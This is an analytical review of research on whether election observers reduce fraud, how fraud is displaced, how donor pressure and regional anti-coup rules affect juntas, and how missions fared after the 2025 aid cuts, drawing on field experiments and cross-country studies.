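The effects of election observers are easier to test than those of most help for national institutions, because a national election takes place at thousands of polling stations. Researchers can compare the official results from stations that observers visited with those from stations they didn't. These comparisons have found some of the largest effects in the research on democracy assistance. But they mostly measure what happens at polling stations on a single day, and a government can also cheat elsewhere and at other times.

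### How observers could reduce fraud

The simplest way observers can reduce fraud is by deterring it. An official who planned to stuff a ballot box may hold off while an observer is in the room. International teams usually visit 10 to 20 polling stations in a day without announcing their route, so officials at other stations can't rule out a visit.

Observers' reports can also provide evidence for protests, court cases or cuts in aid. Fear of these reactions could restrain a government even at polling stations that no observer visits.

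*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde 2011) argues that governments began inviting observers to signal that they were honest. An honest government loses little by letting foreigners watch, while a cheating one risks exposure, so an invitation should help donors tell them apart. But once donors rewarded invitations, cheating governments issued them too. By 2006 observers attended more than 80% of the world's national elections, including ones held by Vladimir Putin and Robert Mugabe. An invitation therefore reveals little now, although refusing observers still looks suspicious. After Iran's disputed election in 2009, President Barack Obama said outsiders couldn't be sure what had happened, partly because there had been no international observers.

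Comparisons between countries suffer from selection bias, because observers tend to go where people expect trouble. After 1989, observers attended 69% of the elections that had raised serious concerns about fraud beforehand. The better studies compare polling stations within one election.

### Armenia and Indonesia

In February 2003 Armenia's president, Robert Kocharian, ran for re-election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Western and post-Soviet states, sent 233 observers. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations, chosen only to cover the whole country and avoid overlap. The staff had no data on how people at each station were likely to vote, so Hyde treats their choices as nearly random, which makes the election a natural experiment.

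Kocharian averaged 54.2% of the vote at unobserved stations and 48.3% at observed ones, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. His official total was 49.48%, below the 50% he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers had visited about 42% of stations, so a loss of 5.9 points at each would have lowered his national total by roughly 2.5 points. That would mean the observers caused the runoff, which Kocharian then won.

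In the runoff, the gap between observed and unobserved stations was only 2.0 points. But Kocharian did 4.0 points worse at stations that observers had visited in the first round. Hyde suggests that officials at these stations expected another visit. The same pattern would appear if these stations had been less favourable to Kocharian from the start.

That possibility is the study's main weakness. Observers visited 70% of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 28% in the region of Aragatsotn, so if the president was less popular in the capital, he would have done worse at observed stations even without fraud. The gap changed only slightly, to 5.5 points, when Hyde accounted for whether stations were urban and whether they were near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from. Hyde could not check the first round directly because she had no earlier results or polls for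 individual stations.

The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises a different objection: the observers' presence could have changed the results without reducing fraud. Hyde's next study shows that this can happen.

Hyde worked with the Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections, to assign observers at random in Indonesia's presidential runoff of September 2004. The analysis covered 1,822 villages and urban neighbourhoods. Few people expected much cheating, and the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, lost and left office peacefully. She received about 6.5% more votes in villages on the observers' lists than in the others. Observers reached less than a quarter of the villages on their lists, so Hyde estimated a larger effect for an actual visit, an increase of 32% in Megawati's vote, or 446 votes per village. Her opponent's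 vote did not clearly change.

Hyde's explanation is that some polling stations closed early. Stations could close at 11:30 instead of 1:00 if every registered voter had voted, but some closed before then. Observers often said they might come back to watch the closing, which gave officials a reason to stay open. If Megawati's supporters were slower to turn out, the extra time would have helped her.

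This account is plausible, but the 32% estimate is probably too high. Indonesia had about 300 voters per polling station, and observers visited an average of one or two stations in each village they reached. With turnout at about 72%, fewer than 150 people at those stations would otherwise have stayed at home, too few to account for 446 extra votes. News of the visits may have spread to other stations. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 58%, and an effect near the bottom of that range is much easier to believe.

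### Moscow and Afghanistan

During Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, the economist Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the blog Election Updates, the true vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was at least 11 percentage points below its official share. The figure is a minimum because observers may not have stopped all the fraud at the stations they watched.

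Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) notes that United Russia would have lost its parliamentary majority if its vote had dropped 5 points nationwide. But Moscow isn't representative of Russia as a whole. *Election observer effects* describes a separate trial during the same election, in which researchers randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 cities and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Those cities may have had less fraud, or the observers there may have been less able to prevent it. Officials may also have changed the numbers after the observers left.

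Fraud of that last kind was common in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, photographed the vote tallies at individual polling centres and compared them with the official figures about a month later, after officials had added up the results. The two sets of numbers should match in an honest count, but they differed at 78% of the locations in the sample.

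Callen and Long then tested whether the threat of being photographed would reduce fraud. They chose 238 of 471 polling centres at random and gave each centre's manager a letter explaining that someone would photograph the tallies and compare them with the final results. The letters had these effects:

| Outcome | Without a letter | With a letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centres where candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials | 18.9% | 8.1% |
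| Votes for a politically powerful candidate, per polling location | about 21 | about 15 |

A few votes per location could change who won a seat, because each province elected several members of parliament and the lowest-placed winner often finished only slightly ahead of the highest-placed loser.

The letters also carried a believable threat because a UN-backed complaints commission could cancel votes. It threw out about a quarter of all ballots in that election, which changed who won 30 seats. Callen and Long knew of no candidate who received a criminal penalty, so the main risk was losing the stolen votes. The same letter might do little in a country where the ruling party controls the body that hears complaints. The trial covered only 19 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces.

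Photographing every polling station's tally shows where officials changed the numbers. A parallel vote count, like those civic groups ran in Serbia and Ukraine, estimates the true national result from the tallies at a sample of stations.

### When fraud moves to other polling stations

A party that can't cheat at a polling station with observers may cheat at one without them. This shift of manipulation from a watched place, time or method to an unwatched one is called displacement. It makes observers look more effective than they are, because fraud rises at the unobserved stations that researchers use for comparison.

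In the invented example below, a constituency has 100 polling stations, and each would have 100 false votes if nobody were watching, or 10,000 in total. Observers halve fraud at the stations they watch, but the party moves half of the false votes it loses there to unobserved stations.

| Stations observed | False votes at each observed station | False votes at each unobserved station | Total false votes | True reduction | Gap between observed and unobserved stations |
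| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50 | 111 | 9,250 | 7.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | 8,750 | 12.5% | 60% |
| 80 | 50 | 200 | 8,000 | 20% | 75% |

With 30 observers, the party loses 1,500 false votes at the observed stations and adds 750 at the other 70. Total fraud falls by 750 votes out of 10,000, or 7.5%, even though observed stations have 55% less fraud than unobserved ones. If the party moved all 1,500 votes, total fraud would not fall, and the gap between observed and unobserved stations would be even wider.

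Researchers can detect displacement by randomly varying the density of observers and checking whether fraud rises at unobserved stations. In the example, as observers cover more of a constituency, the party has fewer places to put its false votes, so the number at each unobserved station rises from 111 to 200.

Displacement can't explain much of the Moscow result, because observers covered only 5% of the city's stations. Even if United Russia had moved every lost vote elsewhere, its share at the other stations would have risen by only about 0.6 points. For the same reason, although the trial was a good way to measure fraud, the observers can't have reduced it in the city as a whole by much more than half a point.

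For *Electoral fraud or violence* (2019), Asunka, Brierley and colleagues worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups that fielded 4,000 observers for the country's 2012 election. The researchers randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its polling stations, then chose the stations at random. They looked for stations with more ballots in the box than voters had cast, and for stations that recorded more votes than they had registered voters. Both signs of fraud appear in official counts, so the team could also measure fraud where it had no observers.

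*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, Hanson's short summary of the trial, reports that fraud was about 60% less likely at observed polling stations. Heavy observer coverage raised one sign of fraud at unobserved stations (more votes than registered voters) by only 13%, so observers seem to have reduced fraud overall.

That average combines two opposite patterns. Fraud also fell at unobserved stations in closely fought constituencies, but it rose sharply at unobserved stations in the strongholds of the two main parties. Asunka and colleagues argue that a dominant party has the local contacts to reorganize its cheating at short notice. In the competitive constituencies, party activists instead moved violence to unobserved stations, which takes less organization. An authoritarian ruling party may be dominant almost everywhere, so the stronghold results are probably the better guide to how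 it would respond.

The trial compared constituencies at three observer densities, none of them zero. It therefore shows what happens when coverage rises from 30% to 80%, but not how much fraud the first observers in a constituency prevent or displace.

An earlier Ghanaian trial did include constituencies without observers, but it studied voter registration instead of voting. In 2008 Ghana's electoral commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some people had mistakenly registered again after losing their cards, but the main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally. Extra names on the register make turnout look less suspicious when a party adds extra votes on election day.

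Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, chose 13 constituencies at random to receive registration observers and compared them with 26 that received none. Within the 13, they sent observers to about a quarter of the local electoral areas, also at random. This let them test whether registration rose more in areas close to an observed one. The number of registered voters grew by an average of about 26% between 2004 and 2008, and the observers had three effects on that growth:

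- It was 3.5 percentage points lower in observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituency.
- It was 2.7 points higher for each observed area within 5 kilometres.
- It was 4.1 points lower throughout constituencies that had any observers.

An unobserved area with one observed neighbour therefore grew by 1.4 points less than areas in constituencies with no observers. With two observed neighbours, it would have grown by 1.3 points more than those areas. When Ichino and Schündeln left neighbours out of the analysis, they found no clear effect of observers.

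Overall, they estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, a small net gain. This estimate depends on the constituency-wide effect, which was not significant at the 5% level. Without that effect, their other estimates imply that displacement would have exceeded the reductions in observed areas.

Callen and Long found the opposite of displacement in Afghanistan. Powerful candidates lost about seven more votes at a centre when another centre within a kilometre had also received a letter. Managers may have heard about their neighbours' letters and expected photographs too. Changing a tally also requires a cooperative official, whereas a party agent in Ghana could drive supporters to another registration centre. Displacement is likely to be worse where cheating is easy to move.

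### Other methods and earlier dates

A government can also replace ballot stuffing with methods that observers are less likely to see or criticize. The OSCE condemned widespread fraud in Armenia's 2003 election. Before the 2007 parliamentary election, President Kocharian's side encouraged biased media coverage and pressured public employees to campaign for it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. Pro-government forces won, and the observers judged the election acceptable.

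The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. They found that the rule of law and media freedom tended to decline after elections with high-quality observers. They argue that governments that can't safely stuff ballot boxes turn to controlling courts and the press. This could leave a country worse off than false ballots in one election would, because a captured court can protect the government for years.

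But selection bias may explain part of this finding, because a government suspected of planning fraud may also be planning to weaken the courts. The Armenian example is inconclusive too, since nobody knows whether Kocharian would have left the media alone if the OSCE had stayed away.

Station-level trials can't settle the matter either, because observed and unobserved stations share the same courts and national media. This may partly explain why, as *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* notes, trials tend to find benefits while cross-country studies tend to find no effect or harm. The two kinds of study measure different things, so both could be right.

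Observer missions have adapted too, and the more established organizations now follow registration and campaigning as well as the vote. Hyde describes an arms race in which governments find subtler methods and observers learn to recognize them. Subtler methods usually take more effort and planning than stuffing a ballot box, so observers may still make it harder to steal an election, even if governments keep trying. Not every substitute is subtle, though. The American Prospect noted that Afghan candidates turned to other kinds of cheating when the photographs made it risky to change the tallies.

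### Friendly missions

A government can invite observers who won't report fraud, rather than hide the fraud. Russia has encouraged this since the early 2000s. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries, began sending missions that praised elections the OSCE had criticized. According to Hyde, a Russian non-governmental organization with nearly the same name began doing this too in 2003 and issued almost identical reports.

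Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, identified 141 organizations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. They classed an organization as low-quality if it was neither willing nor able to report fraud. Low-quality groups attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, and by then they were about as common as high-quality ones.

Ten organizations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The OSCE reported that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The CIS, a low-quality observer, called the election competitive and free. Another low-quality group said the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

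Governments also invite these groups for reasons other than covering up fraud. Sunn Bush and colleagues found limited evidence that less democratic governments were more likely to host them. Closer ties to Russia and membership of a regional organization made up mostly of autocracies were better predictors. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), of which it is a member. The study classes SADC as low-quality, even though it trains its observers, because its members don't let it publish final reports. Some of these classifications are therefore open to dispute, but a few doubtful cases can't explain such a large overall increase.

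Established missions also approve some flawed elections. In worldwide data compiled by the political scientist Judith Kelley, their verdicts depended on the interests of their member states and donors as well as on how bad the election was. Observers may also judge a country more leniently if it seems to be making progress. In 2006, the Democratic Republic of Congo held its first multiparty elections in more than 40 years. Hyde writes that the country arguably lacked the basic conditions for a democratic vote, but the missions, which had about 2,000 international observers in total, were generally positive.

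### Protest and violence after critical reports

Friendly missions could succeed by creating enough doubt to discourage protest, even if they convince few people that an election was honest. In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues studied elections from 1990 to 2012 in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. They found less unrest after elections when observer missions disagreed. Conflicting reports may make it harder for people to predict whether others will join a protest.

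A clear condemnation from observers can lead to protests or violence. International criticism helped set off large protests after fraudulent elections in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. PoliSciData's *Election Watchers' Criticisms Can Fuel Post-Election Violence in Africa* describes a 2019 article by the political scientist Inken von Borzyskowski, which links observers' condemnation of African elections to violence afterwards. But observers are more likely to condemn badly rigged elections, which might lead to violence anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contribute.

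The risk still puts observers in a difficult position. Softening a report to keep the peace helps the government that cheated, but if they publish a harsh one, the government may use force against the people who act on it. Incumbents also increasingly push back against missions that accuse them of misconduct, as Ozkaraca and Pratt describe in *Blaming the Refs*.

### Observation since the 2025 funding cuts

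The American cuts of 2025 weakened both election observer groups and the official response to their findings. The International Republican Institute, which has sent observers to many countries, lost most of its staff. The State Department has also reportedly been silent on the fairness of foreign elections, and governments have less to fear from a critical report when they don't expect Washington to act on it.

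The European Union still sends observers, but international missions can usually watch only a small fraction of polling stations. The Carter Center had 57 observers in Indonesia for more than 500,000 stations, whereas the Ghanaian coalition had 4,000 in a much smaller country. Coverage on that scale depends on domestic groups, and the cuts to American grants for civil society will probably make it harder for many of them to recruit, train and transport observers. USAID also helped to pay for the Afghan trial, so there may be less money to test which methods work.

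Friendly missions depend mainly on other governments, so the American cuts shouldn't affect them much. Sunn Bush and colleagues' count ends in 2020, so it can't show whether these missions have become more common as American support for their competitors has fallen.

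## Donor pressure and elections after coups

A coup can be over within hours, often before foreign governments have agreed on a response. The new leaders then spend months finding money to pay soldiers and keep the economy going, which gives donors time to bargain with them. Since the end of the Cold War, donors have mainly demanded an election.

In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2013) compared successful coups before and after 1991. Most of the earlier coups put lasting rulers in power. Competitive elections followed most of the later ones, and came soonest in the countries that depended most on Western aid.

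The reported share of coups followed by elections within five years differs between versions of the work. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), an earlier draft of the article, puts it at 25% for coups from 1960 to 1990 and 74% for coups from 1991 to 2004. *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a Monkey Cage blog post about a later draft, gives the second figure as two-thirds, and the abstract of the published article claims only a majority. The 2011 draft counts just 43 coups in the later period, so the gap between 74% and two-thirds is about three coups, and the share more than doubled by either figure.

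An election counts as competitive in this research if the law allows an opposition, more than one party can run, and the incumbent's office is at stake. A quite unfair election could meet that standard, but many of these elections changed who governed. In the draft, the coup's leader was out of power after 76% of the post-Cold War elections, and the sitting leader lost office in 51%. Observers judged 82% of the elections they monitored to be free of fraud, though established missions sometimes approve flawed elections.

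### The two-stage model

Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a model in which a plotter makes two decisions. The first is whether to attempt a coup. If it succeeds, the second is whether to hold elections or try to stay in power without them. The plotter values each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means holding on to power and 0 means losing everything. Both decisions depend on four numbers:

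- a is the probability that the coup succeeds.
- b is the probability that its leader can then hold power without elections.
- m is the value of elections to the plotter, which depends on how much the plotter likes the policies that voters would choose.
- s is the value of the status quo, meaning life under the current government.

A leader who has taken power keeps it if b is greater than m, and otherwise calls elections. The plotter looks ahead to that choice and attempts the coup if:

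a × (the larger of b and m) > s

In the invented examples below, the coup has an even chance of success (a = 0.5) and the status quo is worth 0.3 to the plotter.

| Value of elections (m) | Chance of holding power without them (b) | Value of attempting the coup | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Coup, and the leader stays |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.325 | Coup, and the leader stays |
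| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | No coup |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | Coup, then elections |

Without outside pressure, the first plotter takes power and keeps it. Mild pressure that lowers b to 0.65 changes only the leader's odds of survival. Stronger pressure that lowers b to 0.4 prevents the coup, even though donors would apply it only after a coup, because the plotter expects a coup to end in elections, which aren't worth the risk.

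The plotter in the last row much prefers what voters want to what the current government is doing, so the same pressure doesn't prevent the coup. Goemans and Marinov put Turkey's 1960 coup and Portugal's 1974 coup in this category of coups, where officers remove an unpopular government and promise new elections. Donor pressure should therefore deter coups more when voters like the government than when they don't.

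The share of coups that lead to elections could also rise without any junta changing its plans. If pressure deters plotters who want to stay in power, most of the remaining coups will be by people who were willing to hold elections anyway. This seems to be only part of the explanation. In the draft's figures, coups with no election within five years fell from about 4.0 a year before 1991 to 0.8 a year afterwards, but coups followed by an election rose from about 1.4 a year to 2.3, and deterrence can't explain that rise. Some of it may come from the new and unstable states that appeared when the Soviet Union broke up.

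It is also unclear whether donors caused the fall in coups. Goemans and Marinov acknowledge that rising incomes and more professional armies probably contributed. If fear of losing aid were deterring plotters, countries that relied heavily on aid should have had fewer coups after 1991 than similar countries that didn't. The draft's provisional estimates show no such difference, although they are too imprecise to rule one out.

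The model also implies a problem with offering coup leaders a safe way out. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) reports that General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections, but first secured immunity for himself and the other plotters. Leaders have good reason to want such guarantees. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch 2023) cites figures from the political scientist Michael Miller showing that more than a third of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who leave by regular means.

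Immunity raises m, which makes a junta more willing to hold elections but also makes attempting a coup more attractive. Suppose b is 0.4 and the prospect of immunity raises m from 0.55 to 0.65. With the other numbers unchanged, the value of attempting the coup rises from 0.275 to 0.325, and a plotter who would not have attempted it now does.

### What else changed when the Cold War ended

Marinov and Goemans treat the end of the Cold War much like a natural experiment. While the superpowers competed, Western governments sometimes opposed coups and sometimes helped with them, depending on whose side the officers were on. After the Soviet collapse, they had less reason to tolerate friendly juntas. The collapse, and therefore the change in Western policy, had nothing to do with whether any particular junta was inclined to hold elections.

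Many other things changed at about the same time, so Marinov and Goemans checked whether the change was greater where Western donors had more leverage. If donor pressure mattered, reliance on aid should predict elections after 1991 but not before.

The draft supports this. Between 1991 and 2001, the estimated chance that a junta would hold a competitive election in a given year was 12% in countries that received very little aid and 30% in those that received a great deal. Before 1991, aid made no detectable difference. Donors also appear to have carried out their threats. Western aid fell by an average of 20% following coups after 1991, but did not change on average following earlier ones. Countries that held elections were more likely to get their aid back.

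The rise from 12% to 30% overstates the effect of aid in a typical case, because it compares a country two standard deviations below average aid with one two standard deviations above. Aid averaged 9% of GDP across the draft's whole sample, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the first country would have to receive a negative amount of aid. By the same estimates, additional aid worth 10% of GDP would raise a junta's yearly chance of holding an election from, say, 20% to about 25%.

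The contrast with the Cold War is also weaker than it looks. The estimated effect during the Cold War is close to zero, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the estimate for the later period. A rough calculation from the draft's standard errors suggests that the difference between the two periods is not statistically significant.

Countries with little aid changed as well. A junta with a constant 12% chance of holding an election each year has a 47% chance of holding one within five years. That is nearly twice the average share before 1991, so dependence on aid can't be the whole explanation.

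Goemans stresses that Soviet aid disappeared almost overnight, which left coup leaders with no patron other than the West. This fits with donor pressure, but the West's threats may have worked as much because of Soviet weakness as because of Western resolve. France also changed its policy. After 1991, former French colonies were more likely to hold elections after a coup than other countries with similar levels of aid. Goemans and Marinov suggest that this was due to pressure from Paris, possibly including the threat of French troops. American policy had started to change in the 1980s, especially in Latin America, so 1991 is only an approximate dividing line.

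Investors may matter more than donors. *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization* (Powell and Chacha, 2017) analysed more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010 and found that democracy was more likely to follow where a country traded heavily and its economy relied on contracts between strangers, such as bank deposits and loans. The paper argues that a coup frightens the people such an economy depends on, and that officers give up power to regain their confidence. After the 1999 coup in Côte d'Ivoire, for example, trade and investment suffered, and income per person fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000.

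This suggests that some juntas would hand over power even if no donor demanded it. It doesn't contradict the finding on aid, because the countries that depend on aid are mostly not the ones that depend on trade.

### Elections without democracy

Powell and Chacha also found that between 16% and 25% of countries were democratic five years after a coup, depending on which of four standard classifications they used. In the data for the 2011 draft, which covers 1960 to 2004, competitive elections followed about 35% of all coups within five years. The two studies use different lists of coups and different periods, but it seems likely that many of the elections did not lead to democracy. The political scientist Oisín Tansey similarly concluded in 2016, according to Dahl and Gleditsch's summary, that coups rarely produce high-quality democracy even when elections and real competition follow.

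A coup leader may even hold an election in order to stay in power. Grewal and Kureshi (2018) explain some authoritarian elections as attempts to make an illegal takeover look legitimate. The two-stage model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that elections put voters in charge of policy. A general who can run, control the count and win keeps nearly the full value of power after an election, so a demand for elections would hardly deter him from a coup.

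Coups against dictators are the hardest cases for the optimistic view, even though supporters of "democratic coups" expect the most benefit from them. Successful coups against dictators brought democracy within two years in 14% of cases between 1950 and 1989, and in 40% between 1990 and 2015. But half of the later coups replaced one dictatorship with another, and the remaining tenth or so only changed the leader. The new dictatorships tended to be more repressive than the ones they replaced.

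When researchers follow each dictatorship over time, they find that coups since 1990 have had no statistically clear effect on the chance of democracy but have made a new dictatorship more likely. Powell and Clayton Thyne reported in 2014 that authoritarian regimes were about twice as likely to democratize after a recent coup, but that result does not hold up well once the analysis accounts for military rule. Military regimes have more coups and also give up power more readily, so coups can appear to cause democracy when military rule explains both.

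These findings don't refute Marinov and Goemans, who studied what leaders do after a successful coup, not whether the country would have been better off without one. The rise from 14% to 40% even fits their argument. A donor could reasonably press every junta for elections and still believe that coups are a bad way to remove dictators.

The kind of government overthrown may explain some of the overall increase in elections. Democracies tend to recover quickly after a coup, and a larger share of recent coups may have overthrown democracies. But Goemans and Marinov checked whether elections came sooner in countries that had been electoral democracies and found no clear difference.

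Domestic pressure matters too. Dahl and Gleditsch found that coups tended to move countries towards democracy when they coincided with mass protest. Protest had almost twice as large an effect on democratic change if there had also been a coup, because a coup shows that the regime is divided. Successful coups without protest tended to make countries more autocratic. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship wanted to end its colonial wars and had not set out to create a democracy. Huge crowds then took to the streets, and demonstrations the following year strengthened the moderates in the army.

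The prospects for democracy also depend on who leads the coup. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found that coups by top officers usually keep autocracy in place. These officers do well under the existing system, so they have less reason to want a new one.

Some researchers have argued that even failed coups help democracy, because they frighten dictators into reform. Powell, Chacha and Smith examined every African transition to democracy that followed a failed coup and were more pessimistic. Many of these transitions took several years, so it is hard to credit them to the failed coup.

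### Condemning a junta or working with it

Donors have to decide how to treat a junta before they know whether it will keep its promises. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted the United States to stop its aid. Leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee replied that the United States would lose its influence over the generals if it did. President Barack Obama avoided calling the takeover a coup, a label that would have legally required the United States to restrict aid. The aid continued, but Egypt did not return to democracy.

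Thyne and Hitch's *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (2020) found that coup leaders supported by democratic countries and organizations tended to move towards elections, while those who faced condemnation tended towards authoritarian rule. It argues that leaders with foreign support hold elections to keep it, while condemned leaders concentrate on survival.

Selection bias could produce the same pattern. Outsiders will probably be friendlier to a junta that names a civilian prime minister and an election date than to one that shoots protesters. If they can guess well which juntas will hand over power, their support will correlate with democracy even if it has no effect.

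An earlier study gives more reason to condemn coups. Thyne, Powell and colleagues argued in *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018) that hostile reactions should shorten a coup leader's time in office, and found that international responses strongly affected how long these leaders lasted. Responses from individual states seemed to matter most during the Cold War, and those from international organizations afterwards, though the evidence for this difference was tentative.

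Both findings could be true, because a coup leader can be removed without democracy being restored. Coup leaders are insecure in any case, and Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than half last two years. If foreign condemnation encourages other officers to overthrow the leader, the junta's rule ends sooner, but another junta replaces it. A leader who expects such a challenge might also arrest more rivals, so the government would be more repressive as well as shorter-lived.

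In the two-stage model, a leader calls elections only when they are worth more than trying to hold power without them. Pressure can change that decision only if it affects the two choices differently. A penalty that stays in place whatever the junta does could still deter future plotters, but it gives the current leader no new reason to hold a vote. To get elections from a junta already in power, donors have to convince it that the penalty will end once it holds them. Thyne and Hitch note that governments apply their own written rules on coups inconsistently, so coup leaders often have to guess how governments will respond.

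Autocratic sponsors weaken the incentive further by replacing aid that Western donors withhold. Within about a week of Morsi's removal, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised Egypt around $12 billion. American aid was roughly $1.5 billion a year, so cutting all of it might not have changed the generals' minds. The Gulf money also makes Egypt a poor test of whether support works better than condemnation, because the army could ignore either.

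### Coups since 2020

Goemans and Marinov stopped their main analysis at 2001, partly to keep China's growing role in poorer countries from affecting the results. That helped them isolate Western pressure, but their estimates therefore come from an unusual decade in which the West had few competitors.

Mali shows how much may have changed. After its 2012 coup, The Monkey Cage cited the country's reliance on Western aid as a reason to expect elections, and Mali elected a president the following year. Officers overthrew that president in August 2020 and promised elections, but five years later Mali had not held a presidential vote.

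Other coup leaders, including those in Gabon and Guinea, have held and won elections within five years of taking power. Both cases might count as successes in a tally of elections in which opponents could legally run. In the 2011 draft, by contrast, about three-quarters of post-Cold War elections left the coup's leader out of power. If leaders now expect to win the elections that donors demand, the share of coups followed by elections could stay high even as donor pressure becomes much less effective at removing coup leaders from power.

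A full comparison isn't possible yet, because five years have not passed since the coups of 2022 and 2023. But the conditions that Goemans described in 2014 have clearly weakened. Coup leaders have more sources of money and weapons, and Western donors have less aid to withhold. Total American aid fell by more than half in 2025.

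## Regional anti-coup rules and their enforcement

Donors bargain with a junta after it has taken power, and plotters can't know beforehand which donors will object or for how long. Regional organizations have tried to remove this uncertainty with rules that define the offence and set the penalty in advance. African governments have written the most detailed rules.

### The African Union's rules

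For decades the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the AU's predecessor, treated coups as its members' internal affairs. That changed after soldiers in Sierra Leone overthrew an elected president in May 1997. African leaders condemned the coup, and Nigerian-led troops put the president back in office the following year.

In July 2000 the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) adopted the Lomé Declaration. It covers military coups against elected governments, interventions by mercenaries, rebel takeovers, and incumbents who refuse to hand over power after losing a free and fair election. Under the declaration, the OAU would suspend the new government from its decision-making bodies and give it up to six months to restore constitutional rule. After that it could add penalties such as visa bans and trade restrictions.

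The AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, turned suspension into law. Article 30 bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in the AU's activities. The AU's 15-state Peace and Security Council decides when the article applies. Leininger (2014), in *A Strong Norm for Democratic Governance in Africa*, contrasts the OAU's "lip service" to democracy with the AU's intervention in most cases after 2002.

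Neither text dealt with an officer who seizes power, runs for president and wins. The AU covered this case in the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which it adopted in 2007 and which took effect in 2012. Article 25(4) bars people who carry out an unconstitutional change of government from participating in the elections meant to restore democracy and from holding political office. Article 25(5) allows courts to try them. The Charter also expanded the list of offences to include constitutional amendments that block democratic changes of government.

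In *Coup d'état continues to surge*, Dersso and Shewadeg (2025) of Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the AU, call recognition as a legitimate leader the most cherished prize of a coup. They say Article 25(4) was meant to deny coup leaders that recognition.

### ECOWAS and the Organization of American States

ECOWAS can do more than the AU to hurt a junta quickly. A 1999 protocol allows it to send troops if a member's elected government is overthrown. A second protocol, from 2001, declares zero tolerance for unconstitutional power and forbids major changes to election law in the six months before a vote, unless most political actors agree. Members can also close their borders with the offending country. Eight West African states share a currency and a central bank, so if a junta takes over one of them, the other governments can cut it off from its reserves.

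The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted its Democratic Charter in 2001. The charter covers coups and any "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously damages a country's democracy, which could include an elected president's power grab. But the OAS can suspend a member only if diplomacy has failed and two-thirds of the members vote for it. The charter doesn't bar coup leaders from running in elections, and it doesn't provide for military force.

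The OAS has suspended one country under this charter, Honduras. In June 2009, soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica, and the OAS suspended the country within days. The new government did not let Zelaya return to office and stayed in power until the election already scheduled for November. The OAS readmitted Honduras in 2011. It never suspended Venezuela, whose government stripped the elected legislature of its powers. A 2018 resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela received 19 votes, but suspension would have needed 24.

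### The decline before 2019

The political scientist Issaka Souaré counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012 in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (2014). Of these, 63 came before 1990 and only 10 after the Lomé Declaration. Dividing by the length of each period gives the following rates:

| Period | Successful coups | Coups per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
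| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |

Souaré credits the AU's policy with much of the decline, along with help from other organizations and some unrelated factors. The coup rate fell by more than 40% after Lomé, but there were so few coups that chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in five if coups were independent events and their underlying rate had not changed in 2000.

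In *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel studied attempted coups as well as successful ones. They found that coups declined more under the AU than they had at the end of the Cold War, despite the AU's weak economic leverage. Souaré's counts show a similar pattern, with a small drop after 1990 and a larger one after 2000. In 2015, Jacob Wobig also argued that coups are deterred by "democracy clauses", the rules under which regional organizations penalize members whose democracies fall.

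Because the AU's rules covered nearly every African country at once, researchers are mostly comparing Africa before and after 2000, and much else changed between those periods. Several civil wars ended, many economies grew quickly, and more countries held elections that an opposition could win, which gave ambitious people another way to gain office. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, lists both the AU and more open political systems as possible explanations.

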